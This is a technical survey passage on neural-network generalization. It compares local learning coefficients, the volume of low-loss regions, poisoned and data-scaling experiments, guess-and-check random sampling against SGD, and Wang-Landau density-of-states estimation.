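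Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only after much more training. Their networks learned to add numbers modulo a prime p. LLC estimates computed from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalization. But the final LLC was higher in wider networks, even though networks of every width generalized. Their general formula explains this increase, because each hidden neuron adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, or 145 for p = 97, until λ reaches a ceiling. A wider network can therefore have a much higher LLC without a larger generalization gap.

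When two models are of different kinds, the one with the lower LLC can generalize worse. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes two models trained on a sine-like function. A wide ReLU network memorized the data, while a linear model with suitable wave-shaped inputs generalized. The ReLU network had the lower LLC because it had many redundant weights.

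A low LLC doesn't imply a simple function either. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model,

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ is 1/2. It computes f₂ at w = 0, where the loss is so flat that λ is only 1/16. A preference for low λ would favour the lookup table. Lau and colleagues therefore accept that such a preference can't by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. They suspect that the weights of real networks work more like a program than like this artificial dial, and that the LLC may then reflect simplicity after all, but they leave this as an open question.

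In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved a bound for single trained networks. Earlier work, they say, had established the link between the LLC and the gap only empirically. If the weights w lie within a distance δ of a setting w* with the lowest possible expected loss, then with high probability

expected loss at w ≤ training loss at w + 96 √(2λKB/m) + Cδ² + a small margin

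Here λ is the LLC at w*, B is the largest possible loss, and K and C are constants that depend on the model. The number of weights doesn't appear explicitly, so a smaller λ reduces the bound even in a very large network, other things being equal. The factor of 96 makes the bound weak in practice. Even with λ = K = B = 1, it takes about 1.8 million examples to bring the square-root term below 0.1. The term Cδ² doesn't shrink as the data grow, and it is hard to check whether training has ended close enough to such a w*.

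The proof uses a second result, that the number of curved directions at a minimum is at most 2λ. Both results require a smooth loss function, which rules out ReLU networks. Muta and Imaizumi compared the number of curved directions with estimated LLCs. The inequality held roughly for networks with a smooth alternative to the ReLU, but the results for ReLU networks did not clearly support it.

One of their examples also shows that the LLC, like flatness, depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute. In a two-layer linear model with three inputs and ten outputs, three weight settings compute exactly the same function and so have the same test error, but the LLC is 7 at two of them and 10.5 at the third.

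## How volume changes with the amount of training data, 2025

Poisoned networks generalize badly because they were deliberately trained to, but in practice the cause is more often too little training data. Fan and colleagues were the first to measure volume in this case. They started from a small training set A and made larger sets by adding correctly labelled examples, instead of the wrongly labelled ones used for poisoning. Each larger set contains A, so a network that fits the larger set also fits A. The volumes of all the trained networks can therefore be compared in the loss landscape of A, which is the training loss on A as a function of the weights.

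The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, the swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97. The MNIST training sets ranged from 60 images to all 60,000. The smallest training sets had 50 examples for CIFAR-10, 20 for the swiss roll and 188 for arithmetic modulo 97. Most of the networks were fully connected, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons for MNIST. The standard optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

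Fan and colleagues measured volume with Huang and colleagues' random-ray method, using 500 directions per network. Each ray ended where the loss reached 0.1, or 0.01 for modular arithmetic, which has much lower losses. They saw the same trends when they lowered the thresholds tenfold and when they used only 50 directions. Their main comparisons average ten runs that differ in starting weights and choice of training examples.

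### Better networks in smaller regions

In the 60-image MNIST landscape, the networks trained on just those 60 images had the largest volume and the worst test accuracy, 67.5%. Networks trained on all 60,000 images had a much smaller volume and reached 97.7%. Both kinds fit the 60 images, so the gaps between their accuracy on those images and their test accuracy are about 32 and 2 percentage points. Ranking the networks by volume therefore puts them in the wrong order. The ordering was the same on CIFAR-10, where the accuracies were 19.7% and 52.8%.

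Huang and colleagues' margin argument suggests why the low-loss region shrinks as the amount of training data grows. A network that has to separate only 60 images can keep its class boundaries far from all of them, while one trained on 60,000 has to follow the true boundaries in detail, which may bring its boundaries close to some of the original 60. Small changes to its weights then raise the loss more.

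The result fits better with the volume proposal's other claim, that gradient descent favours large regions. A solution with 97.7% accuracy exists in the 60-image landscape, but training on 60 images never finds it, and its small volume may explain why. When more images are added, the 60-image solution no longer fits and its region disappears. At every dataset size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on exactly that much data had larger volumes than those trained on more. Fan and colleagues therefore keep the claim about gradient descent but reject the claim that larger regions always generalize better.

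The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks. Optimizing the loss on A alone lets the boundaries settle wherever A's examples leave the most room, so the same ordering could arise without any preference for volume itself. Gradient descent also does not find the largest region available. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimizes the highest loss in a small neighbourhood instead of the loss at a point, found larger regions than AdamW on the same data. Fan and colleagues call the bias "modest" for a given landscape.

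The experiment is consistent with McAllester's bound, which allows accurate functions to have small volumes. The accurate network is accurate because it was trained on 59,940 images outside A, but its volume on A doesn't account for them. Using volume to compare models trained on different amounts of data therefore misses a major cause of the differences in their generalization gaps.

### A power law on image datasets

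Fan and colleagues also measured each network in the landscape of its own training set. The longest ray dominates the estimate, so with N weights

log V ≈ N log r_max

On the image datasets, r_max fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples D:

r_max ∝ D^α, so V ∝ D^(Nα)

For the fully connected MNIST network, α was −0.1835, so doubling the data shortens the longest ray by about 12%, and a thousandfold increase shortens it by about 72%. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, the thousandfold increase divides the estimated volume of the low-loss region by roughly 10^129,000.

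| Network | α | Test accuracy, all data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.184 | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.085 | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.375 | 88.2% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.339 | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.234 | 75.5% | 23.0% |

(The published figures for SVHN repeat those for Fashion-MNIST digit for digit, presumably by mistake.)

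On both datasets where the comparison is possible, the convolutional network generalizes better and has an exponent closer to zero. Fan and colleagues suggest that a good architecture makes the loss landscape for a small dataset more like the one for the full dataset, so adding data changes it less. But the exponent depends heavily on how it is measured. For the same MNIST networks, lowering the loss threshold to 0.01 changed the exponent to −0.265, and dropping a normalization step changed it to −0.086, almost the value for the convolutional network.

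The power law held over three orders of magnitude, but it can't continue indefinitely. The training loss is an average, so as D grows, its landscape approaches that of the expected loss on new data. If the network can get its expected loss below 0.1, the volume should level off at some positive value; otherwise the region eventually vanishes.

In some models, more data makes solutions flatter. In *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026) calculated the Hessian for a two-layer network whose hidden neurons each see a separate part of the input. The network learns from labels produced by another network of the same design. When it predicted a number, the average and largest curvatures fell along with the test error as the dataset grew, the opposite of Fan and colleagues' pattern. When it chose between two classes,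 curvature and test error reliably fell together only with many more weights than examples. With a lot of data, flatter solutions sometimes had higher test error. The model has no rescaling symmetry, so Dinh and colleagues' objection can't explain the reversal.

### A missing control in the poisoned-network tests

Fan and colleagues repeated the poisoning experiments on 6,000 MNIST and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the volume noticeably smaller. They attribute the exceptions, a few CIFAR-10 runs with very few mislabelled examples, to the networks' low accuracy and to errors in the volume estimate.

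These tests compare a network trained on one dataset with a network trained on the same dataset plus poisoned examples. The poisoned network has to fit more labels as well as wrong ones, and the results on clean data show that adding labels can shrink the volume even when they are all correct. A small volume alone is therefore not evidence of poor generalization. Such a test would rank the 97.7% MNIST network below the 67.5% one. A fair control for a network trained with 180 poisoned examples is a network trained with 180 additional correct ones.

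In Fan and colleagues' measurements, which allow roughly this comparison, wrong data shrank the volume more than the same amount of correct data did. The earlier identity for P(S) gives a reason to expect this. Suppose random networks that fit the 6,000 MNIST images are 95% accurate. Adding one correct example then leaves about 95% of the fitting volume, and adding one wrong example leaves at most 5%. If those fractions stayed constant over 180 examples, the correct ones would divide the volume by about 10^4 and the wrong ones by at least 10^234. The fractions wouldn't stay constant, because the surviving networks change as examples are added. Fan and colleagues measured the local volume rather than the fitting volume, but the difference they found has the same direction.

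The poisoned-network evidence still holds, but in a weaker form. Most narrow regions probably do contain bad solutions, as Fan and colleagues conclude, but a few contain the best ones. Telling them apart by volume requires knowing how much data each network has fitted. The calculation also suggests that the poison result is less informative than it seemed. Whenever randomly drawn networks that fit the training data are right more than half the time, adding a wrong example removes more of the fitting volume than adding a correct one, so the result partly restates the fact that these networks generalize.

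### The same data with different training

The older evidence linking flatness to generalization came mostly from networks trained on the same data in different ways, and Fan and colleagues' results for such networks broadly agree with it. With a fixed number of MNIST examples and ten seeds, smaller batches led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar comparison using curvature. A network trained with small batches had a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 0.19 and a test accuracy of 85.78%, while one trained with large batches had an eigenvalue of 2.24 and an accuracy of 84.17%. Adding the same small amount of noise to the weights raised the small-batch network's loss by 158% and the large-batch network's by 1,932%.

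SAM's accuracy gains are small compared with the gains from more data. SAM increased the volume, but with the full MNIST training set it improved accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.8%. Its largest gains came on the swiss roll with few training examples.

Even with the data fixed, the correlation between volume and accuracy was noisy when Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starts on 1,000 and on 11,000 MNIST images, and on 50 and 800 swiss roll points. Its strength varied with the task and the amount of data, and it was stronger where the networks differed more in accuracy. On MNIST, plain SGD generally found smaller volumes than AdamW but was slightly more accurate (97.9% versus 97.7%). Volume has some predictive value when batch size varies, but changing the optimizer can reverse the relationship.

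### Could many small regions make up the difference?

On the swiss roll and in modular arithmetic, the pattern stopped holding once the dataset was large enough. Networks trained on less data sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on more, and the volumes showed no sign of following a power law. This result is more favorable to the idea that large regions generalize well, but it counts against the idea that training finds the largest region.

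Fan and colleagues reply that training may depend on the total volume of all similar solutions. If there are enough poor solutions, training can be more likely to reach one of them, even when each has a smaller volume than a good solution. As partial support, they note that volumes on these tasks varied about as much between seeds as between dataset sizes, so the individual regions may be nearly equal in volume.

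The reply is logically sound, but it requires a very large number of smaller regions. The swiss roll network has about 4,400 weights, so a region whose radius is 1% smaller in every direction has about 10^19 times less volume. There would have to be 10^19 times as many of these regions to compensate. Reordering the neurons generally doesn't help, because it multiplies the number of good and bad regions alike. There could still be that many, but nobody has counted them, and measuring the volume around one network doesn't reveal how many there are.

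Unless the regions are counted, the reply also weakens the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, where the trained network's region was the largest. If many small regions can together have more volume than a few large ones on the swiss roll, the same could be true on images, and the largest region may not belong to the group with the most total volume. Pakman and colleagues' experiment with 30 digits provides some direct evidence for tiny training sets, because poor solutions held most of the total volume there.

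### Errors large enough to matter

Fan and colleagues have some evidence that random rays rank these regions correctly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the shortest, average and longest rays all gave the same ordering in the smallest landscape, so a lucky direction probably doesn't explain the result. But measuring along 50 rays can't reveal an error that affects every typical ray.

In the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid described earlier, typical rays were too short by a factor of 2.2. Going from 60 to 60,000 MNIST images shortened the longest ray by more than that, a factor of about 3.6. A tenfold increase in data shortened it by a factor of only 1.5, which a change in the region's shape could explain. Real networks may also have regions far more elongated than the ellipsoid.

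Rescaling is less of a problem for volume than for Hessian measures. For the two-weight network, Fan and colleagues calculate that the low-loss area reachable in straight lines is the same from (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), provided the area isn't weighted by a prior. This is because multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 maps the low-loss region onto itself, keeps straight lines straight and leaves areas unchanged. They don't know whether the result extends to larger networks. In general it doesn't, because the scaling factors don't cancel when layers have different sizes, as in Dinh and colleagues' proof.

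The volume measurements use filter normalization, which scales each random weight change in proportion to the size of the weights in that layer or filter. The directions then depend on the network, so the measured volume is no longer the probability of hitting the low-loss region under one prior shared by all networks. Without the normalization, the MNIST trends remained but became noisier.

### Grokking with a fixed training set

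In grokking, the same network trained on the same examples goes from poor to good generalization, which avoids the problem of comparing different amounts of data. Fan and colleagues trained the one-hidden-layer network from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) on about a third of the data. Between 500 and 5,000 passes, the training loss hardly changed and the test accuracy rose sharply, while the volume kept shrinking. The volume had already been shrinking during the long period when test accuracy was flat, so it did not clearly indicate when generalization would begin. Longer training on MNIST barely changed volume or accuracy.

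The shrinkage does not contradict the description-length argument, which says that a wide region implies a short description but allows a narrow region to have one for another reason. Gromov shows that the weights for modular addition can follow a formula made of waves with particular frequencies and phases. Such a formula is short even if every weight it produces must be precise. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) used a compression method to measure network complexity and reports that it peaked during memorization and fell as the network began to generalize. Fan and colleagues cite this work to explain how their final networks could be both sharp and simple.

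Researchers disagree about whether grokked solutions are sharp. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) measured relative flatness, which combines the curvature in the last layer with the size of its weights. In a two-layer transformer, solutions became flatter by this measure just as generalization began. Penalizing flatness delayed generalization, even in image networks that don't normally grok. They concluded that flatness is potentially necessary for generalization.

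Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, used SAM to make solutions flatter. None of 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, although they had by far the smallest top Hessian eigenvalues, so flatness alone was not enough. With weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% of 200 runs generalized, and adding SAM made the transition up to four times faster in passes through the data. Which networks count as flatter also depends on the measure. For one transformer, the top eigenvalue averaged 0.002 without weight decay and 0.055 with it, so the generalizing networks were sharper by this measure. Han and colleagues' measure averaged 48 without weight decay and 9 with it, which makes the generalizing networks flatter, though it varied a lot between runs.

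Results from singular learning theory also seem to contradict the shrinking volume. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a region with a higher local learning coefficient to one with a lower coefficient. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimates of the coefficient grew in proportion to the modulus p for generalizing networks and roughly with p² for networks memorizing a random operation. These results and the shrinking volume can both hold if Fan and colleagues' thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 are too high for the coefficient to determine which volume is larger.

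A construction by Harwani shows how random rays could also mislead about volume. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two entries. A memorizing ReLU network uses one neuron per training example, and a generalizing network needs only four, one for each combination of the first two entries. Harwani proves that the total curvature is the same at both solutions. With strings of length 20, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden neurons in each network (most of them switched off in the generalizing one), the loss curves upward in 10,000 directions at the memorizing solution and in at most 76 at the generalizing one. The distance a typical random ray travels before leaving a region depends on the total curvature, so it is about the same for both, even though the generalizing region is vastly larger at low thresholds under a common prior. If grokking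 has a similar effect on real networks, rays can get shorter because the total curvature rises, even while the number of curved directions falls and the volume at low thresholds grows.

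## Drawing random weights until they fit the data, 2022 to 2025

Measuring the region around one trained network doesn't reveal how many similar regions exist elsewhere in weight space. Guess and check avoids this problem by drawing from the whole space:

1. Draw all the weights at random from the prior.
2. If the network labels every training example correctly, keep it. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

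Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The draws are independent and only networks that fit the data are kept, so the probability that the procedure returns function f is exactly P(f)/P(S). Mingard and colleagues had to approximate this posterior with a Gaussian process, whereas guess and check samples it for networks of any width. A billion small regions contribute as much as one large region of the same total volume, so the average test accuracy of the kept networks estimates the average over the whole fitting region. Comparing that estimate with the accuracy of SGD directly tests whether networks need gradient descent to generalize.

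The scale of the prior doesn't affect the result in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies all the scores by that number, which leaves the predicted labels the same. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 therefore gives the same result as one between −0.2 and 0.2.

The drawback is that this method can require many draws. The number needed for one success follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/P(S). If a network's outputs were independent coin flips, P(S) would be 2^−m for m two-class labels, so fitting 16 labels would take about 65,000 draws on average and fitting 32 would take about 4.3 billion. With ten equally likely classes, fitting 16 labels would take an average of 10^16 draws.

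Real networks give similar images similar outputs, which can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. If random networks that fit the first 16 labels have about an 83% chance of getting each further label right, fitting 32 labels takes about 20 times as many draws on average, compared with 65,536 times as many for coin flips. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found random networks that fit 128 images of the digits 0 and 7. Coin flips would have needed about 3 × 10^38 draws, so the prior must give labellings like the true one much more probability than coin flips do. Harder tasks need more draws, however, and most of the experiments use two classes and at most 32 training images.

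### Comparing networks with the same loss

Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis and introduced guess and check as a test of neural networks. They proposed that networks' bias toward good solutions may come from "the volume disparity of different basins in the loss landscape" (quoted by Scherlis and Belrose). Chiang, Ni and colleagues describe the experiments in *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for the paper. They used LeNet with more than 10,000 weights and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

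The randomly drawn networks had test accuracies very similar to those of networks trained with SGD, even though the same network with other weights could fit the training set and still mislabel 10,000 test images. On MNIST, the randomly drawn networks also did much better than linear models.

This similarity holds only between networks with similar training losses. The raw loss is no use for this comparison, because once a ReLU network labels every training example correctly, scaling up its weights pushes the loss toward zero without changing any prediction. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalized each layer's weights before computing the loss. They then grouped the networks by normalized loss and compared guess-and-check networks with SGD-trained ones within each group. Networks in the lower-loss groups had higher test accuracy, although every network had zero training error.

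According to the slides, SGD would look much better without the bins, because most of the randomly drawn networks have higher losses. Suppose that low-loss networks are 95% accurate and high-loss networks 80% accurate, whichever method produced them. If 90% of the SGD networks and 10% of the random ones have low loss, the SGD networks average 93.5% accuracy and the random ones 81.5%. A bin-by-bin comparison would show no difference, even though the random networks make almost three times as many errors.

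The right comparison depends on what "fit" means. If a network fits only when its normalized loss is below a strict threshold, then most of the fitting volume in this example generalizes well, and SGD contributes by reaching that region quickly. If zero training error is enough, the relevant figure for random networks is 81.5%, and SGD's tendency toward low loss is a real bias within the fitting region.

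For more classes and larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two methods that don't use gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, while random greedy search tries random changes to the best network found so far. The networks they found generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. But neither method samples by volume, because its result depends on where it starts and which changes it accepts. According to the slides, these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. They are evidence for Chiang and colleagues' broader conclusion that the bias toward good solutions doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

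### A better starting point for SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights had lowered SGD's test accuracy. With each method, they produced 2,000 LeNets that fit the same 16 images of 0s and 7s, then measured accuracy on 2,008 test images. They also ran SGD from Kaiming initialization, the usual way of choosing starting weights, which sets their scale separately for each layer. In another experiment, they continued training 500 networks found by guess and check, using SGD.

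| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |
| SGD, starting from guess-and-check networks | 95% |

Large starting weights slow SGD because they make the scores large. If z is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, the slope of the loss with respect to z has size 1/(1 + e^z). This is about 0.45 at z = 0.2 but only 2 × 10^−9 at z = 20. A network with large weights therefore almost stops learning as soon as it gets every training label right, even if the boundary between the classes runs very close to some of the images. With smaller weights, the gradient keeps moving the boundary away from those images.

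The experiment in the last row of the table is the most informative. Its 500 networks already had zero training error and averaged 82.5% test accuracy. Further training with SGD raised the test accuracy of nearly all of them, so SGD was moving within the fitting region toward solutions that random sampling seldom finds. Peleg and Hein conclude that such solutions occupy a small part of the fitting volume.

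The result also undermines the comparison of networks at the same loss level. Properly initialized SGD produced networks with such low normalized losses that hardly any random networks matched them. After only one pass through the data, the losses did overlap, but the SGD networks were still more accurate on average at the same loss, so lower loss can't explain all of SGD's advantage.

### Why the normalization matters

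Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks generalize better under guess and check, which would mean that good solutions take up a growing share of the volume as networks widen. Peleg and Hein traced this finding to how Chiang and colleagues normalized the loss. The original method in effect divides the difference between the two scores by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the score difference with respect to the input, measured at the training and test images. Dividing by the steepest slope at any possible input would give a lower bound on an image's distance from the class boundary.

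A layer that copies its input has a slope of 1 at any width, but its Frobenius norm is 2 with 4 neurons and 10 with 100. The Frobenius method can therefore make a wide network's margin look smaller than that of a narrow network computing the same function. The wide network may then need a larger true margin to fall in the same loss bin, which would tend to select better networks. With Peleg and Hein's normalization, accuracy within a bin fell as width increased, instead of rising.

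Since the two normalizations gave opposite results, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all fitting networks, which needs no normalization. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each training set size, they collected 100 fitting networks with each method and repeated this for four sets of images. They estimated P(S) by dividing the number of fitting networks by the number of draws.

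| Change to the network | P(S) | Guess-and-check accuracy | SGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | About the same | About the same | Higher |
| Deeper | Lower | Lower | About the same or lower |

The widths for MNIST ranged from a LeNet with 269 weights to one with 43,746. Wider LeNets did slightly better under guess and check only on CIFAR-10, and that improvement stopped at a third of the full width. Because SGD improved with width and guess and check didn't, Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Even the narrowest network has weight settings that generalize well, since it generalized much better after SGD had trained it on 400 images. SGD failed to find those settings with fewer images.

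All the networks have zero training error, so higher test accuracy means a smaller generalization gap. As width increased, the gap of SGD-trained networks shrank but the fitting volume, P(S), stayed the same, so volume did not predict the effect of width at all. As depth increased, P(S) fell, and accuracy generally fell too. Only the comparison across depths would support using P(S) to choose an architecture.

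It is less certain why deeper networks have a lower P(S). Peleg and Hein think the reason is that they compute more complex functions. But they also note that random networks can be biased toward giving every image the same label, and a network that does this cannot fit a training set with equal numbers of 0s and 7s. The earlier work on infinitely wide networks showed that depth can strengthen this bias, so deeper networks might have a lower P(S) because their functions are too simple for the task. The values of P(S) alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

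Peleg and Hein expect deeper random networks to improve given enough data, and they don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Pakman and colleagues later found that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank with more data.

### Why a random fitting network can generalize

A theoretical argument predicts that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data will become accurate once the training set is large enough. In *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024), Yakir Berchenko analysed what he called a "naive algorithm", which Pakman and colleagues equate with guess and check. He proved generalization results for randomly drawn trees that compute functions of binary inputs. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues developed the argument for deep networks in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024).

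Suppose a target function produces all the labels, and a randomly drawn network computes that function with probability p. Imagine listing many random networks before looking at the training data. Guess and check tests them in order and stops at the first one that fits. The target function always fits, and it first appears after 1/p draws on average, so the search usually ends within a few times that number. In effect, the procedure chooses from a fixed list of about 1/p functions, however many the architecture can compute.

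The counting argument for short descriptions then applies, with 1/p functions in place of 2^k. A function with an error of at least ε is unlikely to fit by luck once m is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The search can run longer than average, and allowing for this changes the formula only slightly. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that

m > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

is enough for the returned network to have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, over both the training set and the random draws. (They assume that p is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5.) For p = 10^−20 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 1,140 examples are enough. The search itself could take around 10^20 draws, because the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while the limit on the expected number of draws grows with 1/p itself.

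The result is closely related to the earlier bound based on P(S), which is always at least p. Buzaglo and colleagues also derive a statement about the volume of bad solutions. Except for a fraction δ of training sets, networks with an error of ε or more make up less than a fraction δ of the fitting volume, where

δ = 2 exp(−(εm − ln(1/p)) / 6)

With 5,000 examples and the same p and ε, δ is about 3.5 × 10^−15. The volume hypothesis is therefore a theorem when the labels have no noise and the training set is large enough for the given p. For training sets of 16 or 32 images, the theorem gives no useful guarantee unless p is fairly large, so it doesn't conflict with Peleg and Hein's results.

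### Large networks that contain small ones

The bound is useful only if p isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate p by assuming that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels, and that the wider "student" network being sampled has the same depth. Each weight can take Q different values, one of which is zero, and the prior makes all the values equally likely. The activation function must turn zero into zero, as the ReLU does. For fully connected networks with one output and two classes, they prove that

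ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ_l (d*_l d_(l−1) + d*_l)

Here d_l is the number of neurons in layer l of the student, d*_l is the number in the teacher, and d_0 is the number of inputs.

The proof counts how many of the student's weights must take particular values for the student to compute the teacher's function. Suppose both networks separate even from odd MNIST digits, with 784 inputs and one output. The teacher has one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and the student has one of 1,000. The student can compute the same function by copying the teacher's neurons into 10 of its own and setting the outgoing weights of the other 990 to zero. This fixes 8,851 of its 786,001 weights and biases. The remaining 777,150, which lead into the disconnected neurons, can have any values.

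If Q = 4, so that each weight takes 2 bits, p is at least 4^−8,851, or about 10^−5,329. With δ = 0.05, about 123,000 examples are enough for the bound to guarantee an error below 10%. A bound based on all the student's weights would require about 10.9 million examples, and one based on the teacher's architecture about 109,000. The student is 100 times as wide as the teacher but needs only about 13% more data, because nearly all its additional weights are free to vary. Here, each further hidden neuron would raise the requirement by about 14 examples.

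Extra width requires fixing more values in deeper networks, because a surplus neuron can have several outgoing weights that must be zero. A modified design multiplies each neuron's input by an adjustable scale, so that setting the scale to zero switches the neuron off. If two adjacent hidden layers each have 1,000 neurons in the student and 10 in the teacher, this design reduces the number of values that must be fixed between them from 10,010 to 2,100.

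No one knows whether real data have a narrow enough teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. They calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the actual error of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For an error of 30% and 2-bit weights, the teacher would need to have an eighth of ResNet-18's channels and about 241,000 weights. They say such a network could still compute very complicated functions, but they couldn't check whether one exists that labels ImageNet correctly. Their method also covers teachers that make some mistakes, but the data required then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

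Continuous weights create another difficulty, because the chance of drawing a weight of exactly zero is zero. Buzaglo and colleagues handled this only for two-layer networks, by assuming that the training examples lie some distance from the teacher's boundaries. For ordinary Gaussian data, they found that this distance is close to the limit of numerical precision, so the resulting bound is no better than the one for discrete weights.

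Madhow and Wang removed the restriction to two layers by showing that many nearby weight settings compute almost the same function as the teacher. They also allowed an adversary to corrupt some of the labels. The random network must fit the wrong labels exactly, but it can still agree with the true function on most new inputs. If a fixed fraction of the labels is corrupt, the error bound for suitably deep networks is roughly that fraction times the network's width, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 1% corruption and a width of 100, the bound would be uninformative even if the constant were 1. The true error of wide networks on noisy data can be far below the bound.

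### When width hurts and depth helps

Alexander and colleagues studied guess and check in matrix factorization, a simplified model in which the weights form several matrices whose product must reproduce some measurements of an unknown matrix. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the network gets wider, and that gradient descent can do better. As the network gets deeper, guess and check generalizes better. Their results also cover versions with a nonlinear operation between the matrices, and their experiments showed the same effects of width and depth.

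A two-by-two matrix illustrates both effects. Suppose the first row is (1, 2), the second is (3, ?), and the true matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry must be 6. The network multiplies a 2 × k matrix of random weights by a k × 2 matrix, where k is the network's width. It fits the data if the three known entries are correct within a small tolerance.

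With k = 1, every product has rank one, so any network that closely fits the three known entries gives a value near 6 for the fourth. With a large k, each entry is a sum of many random terms. If the weights are independent and scaled to keep these sums moderate, the distributions of the four entries approach independent bell curves centred on zero, so fitting the three known entries gives almost no information about the fourth. Gradient descent can avoid this problem because it tends to find low-rank solutions in some settings, as shown by earlier work that Madhow and Wang cite.

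Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than any other. The product therefore approaches rank one, so a random network that fits the known entries is more likely to predict the missing entry correctly.

Peleg and Hein found a different pattern in image classifiers, where width made almost no difference to random networks and depth made them worse. Correlations between outputs probably explain the difference for width. A very wide random classifier still tends to give similar images similar outputs, so the training labels remain informative about new images. In the matrix example, the correlations between entries disappear as width grows. The effect of depth seems to depend on how well the bias it creates matches the target. Depth pushes random matrix products toward low rank, which suits a low-rank target, but it can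 push random classifiers toward constant outputs, which don't suit a balanced two-class task.

### The typical network and the trained one

Guess and check measures the fitting region as a whole. In Peleg and Hein's main experiment, the typical fitting network classified about 83% of test images correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The architecture and prior alone therefore account for much of the generalization. But the typical fitting network made more than four times as many errors as one trained with SGD from standard starting weights, so SGD doesn't simply sample the fitting region by volume.

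These experiments don't measure the volume around any particular SGD solution. That would require random draws that land near it or at least compute the same function. If none of 2,000 random fitting networks does either, the solution's share of the fitting volume is probably below about 0.15%, but it could be 10^−4 or 10^−4,000.

Good solutions can take up a small share of the total volume even if the region around each one is large. As in Fan and colleagues' reply about the swiss roll, enough small bad regions can together take up more volume than a few large good ones.

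## Counting well-fitting weights by test accuracy, 2022 to 2026

Guess and check rarely works with more than a few dozen training images, and checking every weight setting is no more practical. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that a network with just 100 weights, each either +1 or −1, has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings. A computer checking one per nanosecond would need more than 10^13 years to check them all.

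Physicists had the same problem with magnets. A magnet of 100 atoms that each point up or down has as many arrangements as that network has settings, and they wanted to know how many arrangements have each energy. In 2001, Fugao Wang and David Landau published a way to estimate these numbers even when they differ by many orders of magnitude. The method also works for other quantities and for combinations of them (*Replica-exchange Wang-Landau sampling*, 2014). For a neural network, it can estimate the density of states g(A, Q), the volume of weight space at each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

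Guess and check would usually return a network with the test accuracy at which g is largest among networks with perfect training accuracy. Wang-Landau sampling can therefore test the volume hypothesis on training sets far too large for guess and check. It can't predict the generalization gap of a new network, because it needs the correct test labels to sort the weight settings.

### How Wang-Landau sampling works

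The weight settings can be divided into bins, one for each combination (A, Q). Wang and Landau's *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models* uses the fact that a random walk spends equal time in every bin if it visits each setting with a probability proportional to 1/g, where g is the volume of that setting's bin. Large bins contain more settings, but the walk visits each of those settings less often. Nobody knows g in advance, so the walk uses an estimate from the first step and updates it along the way.

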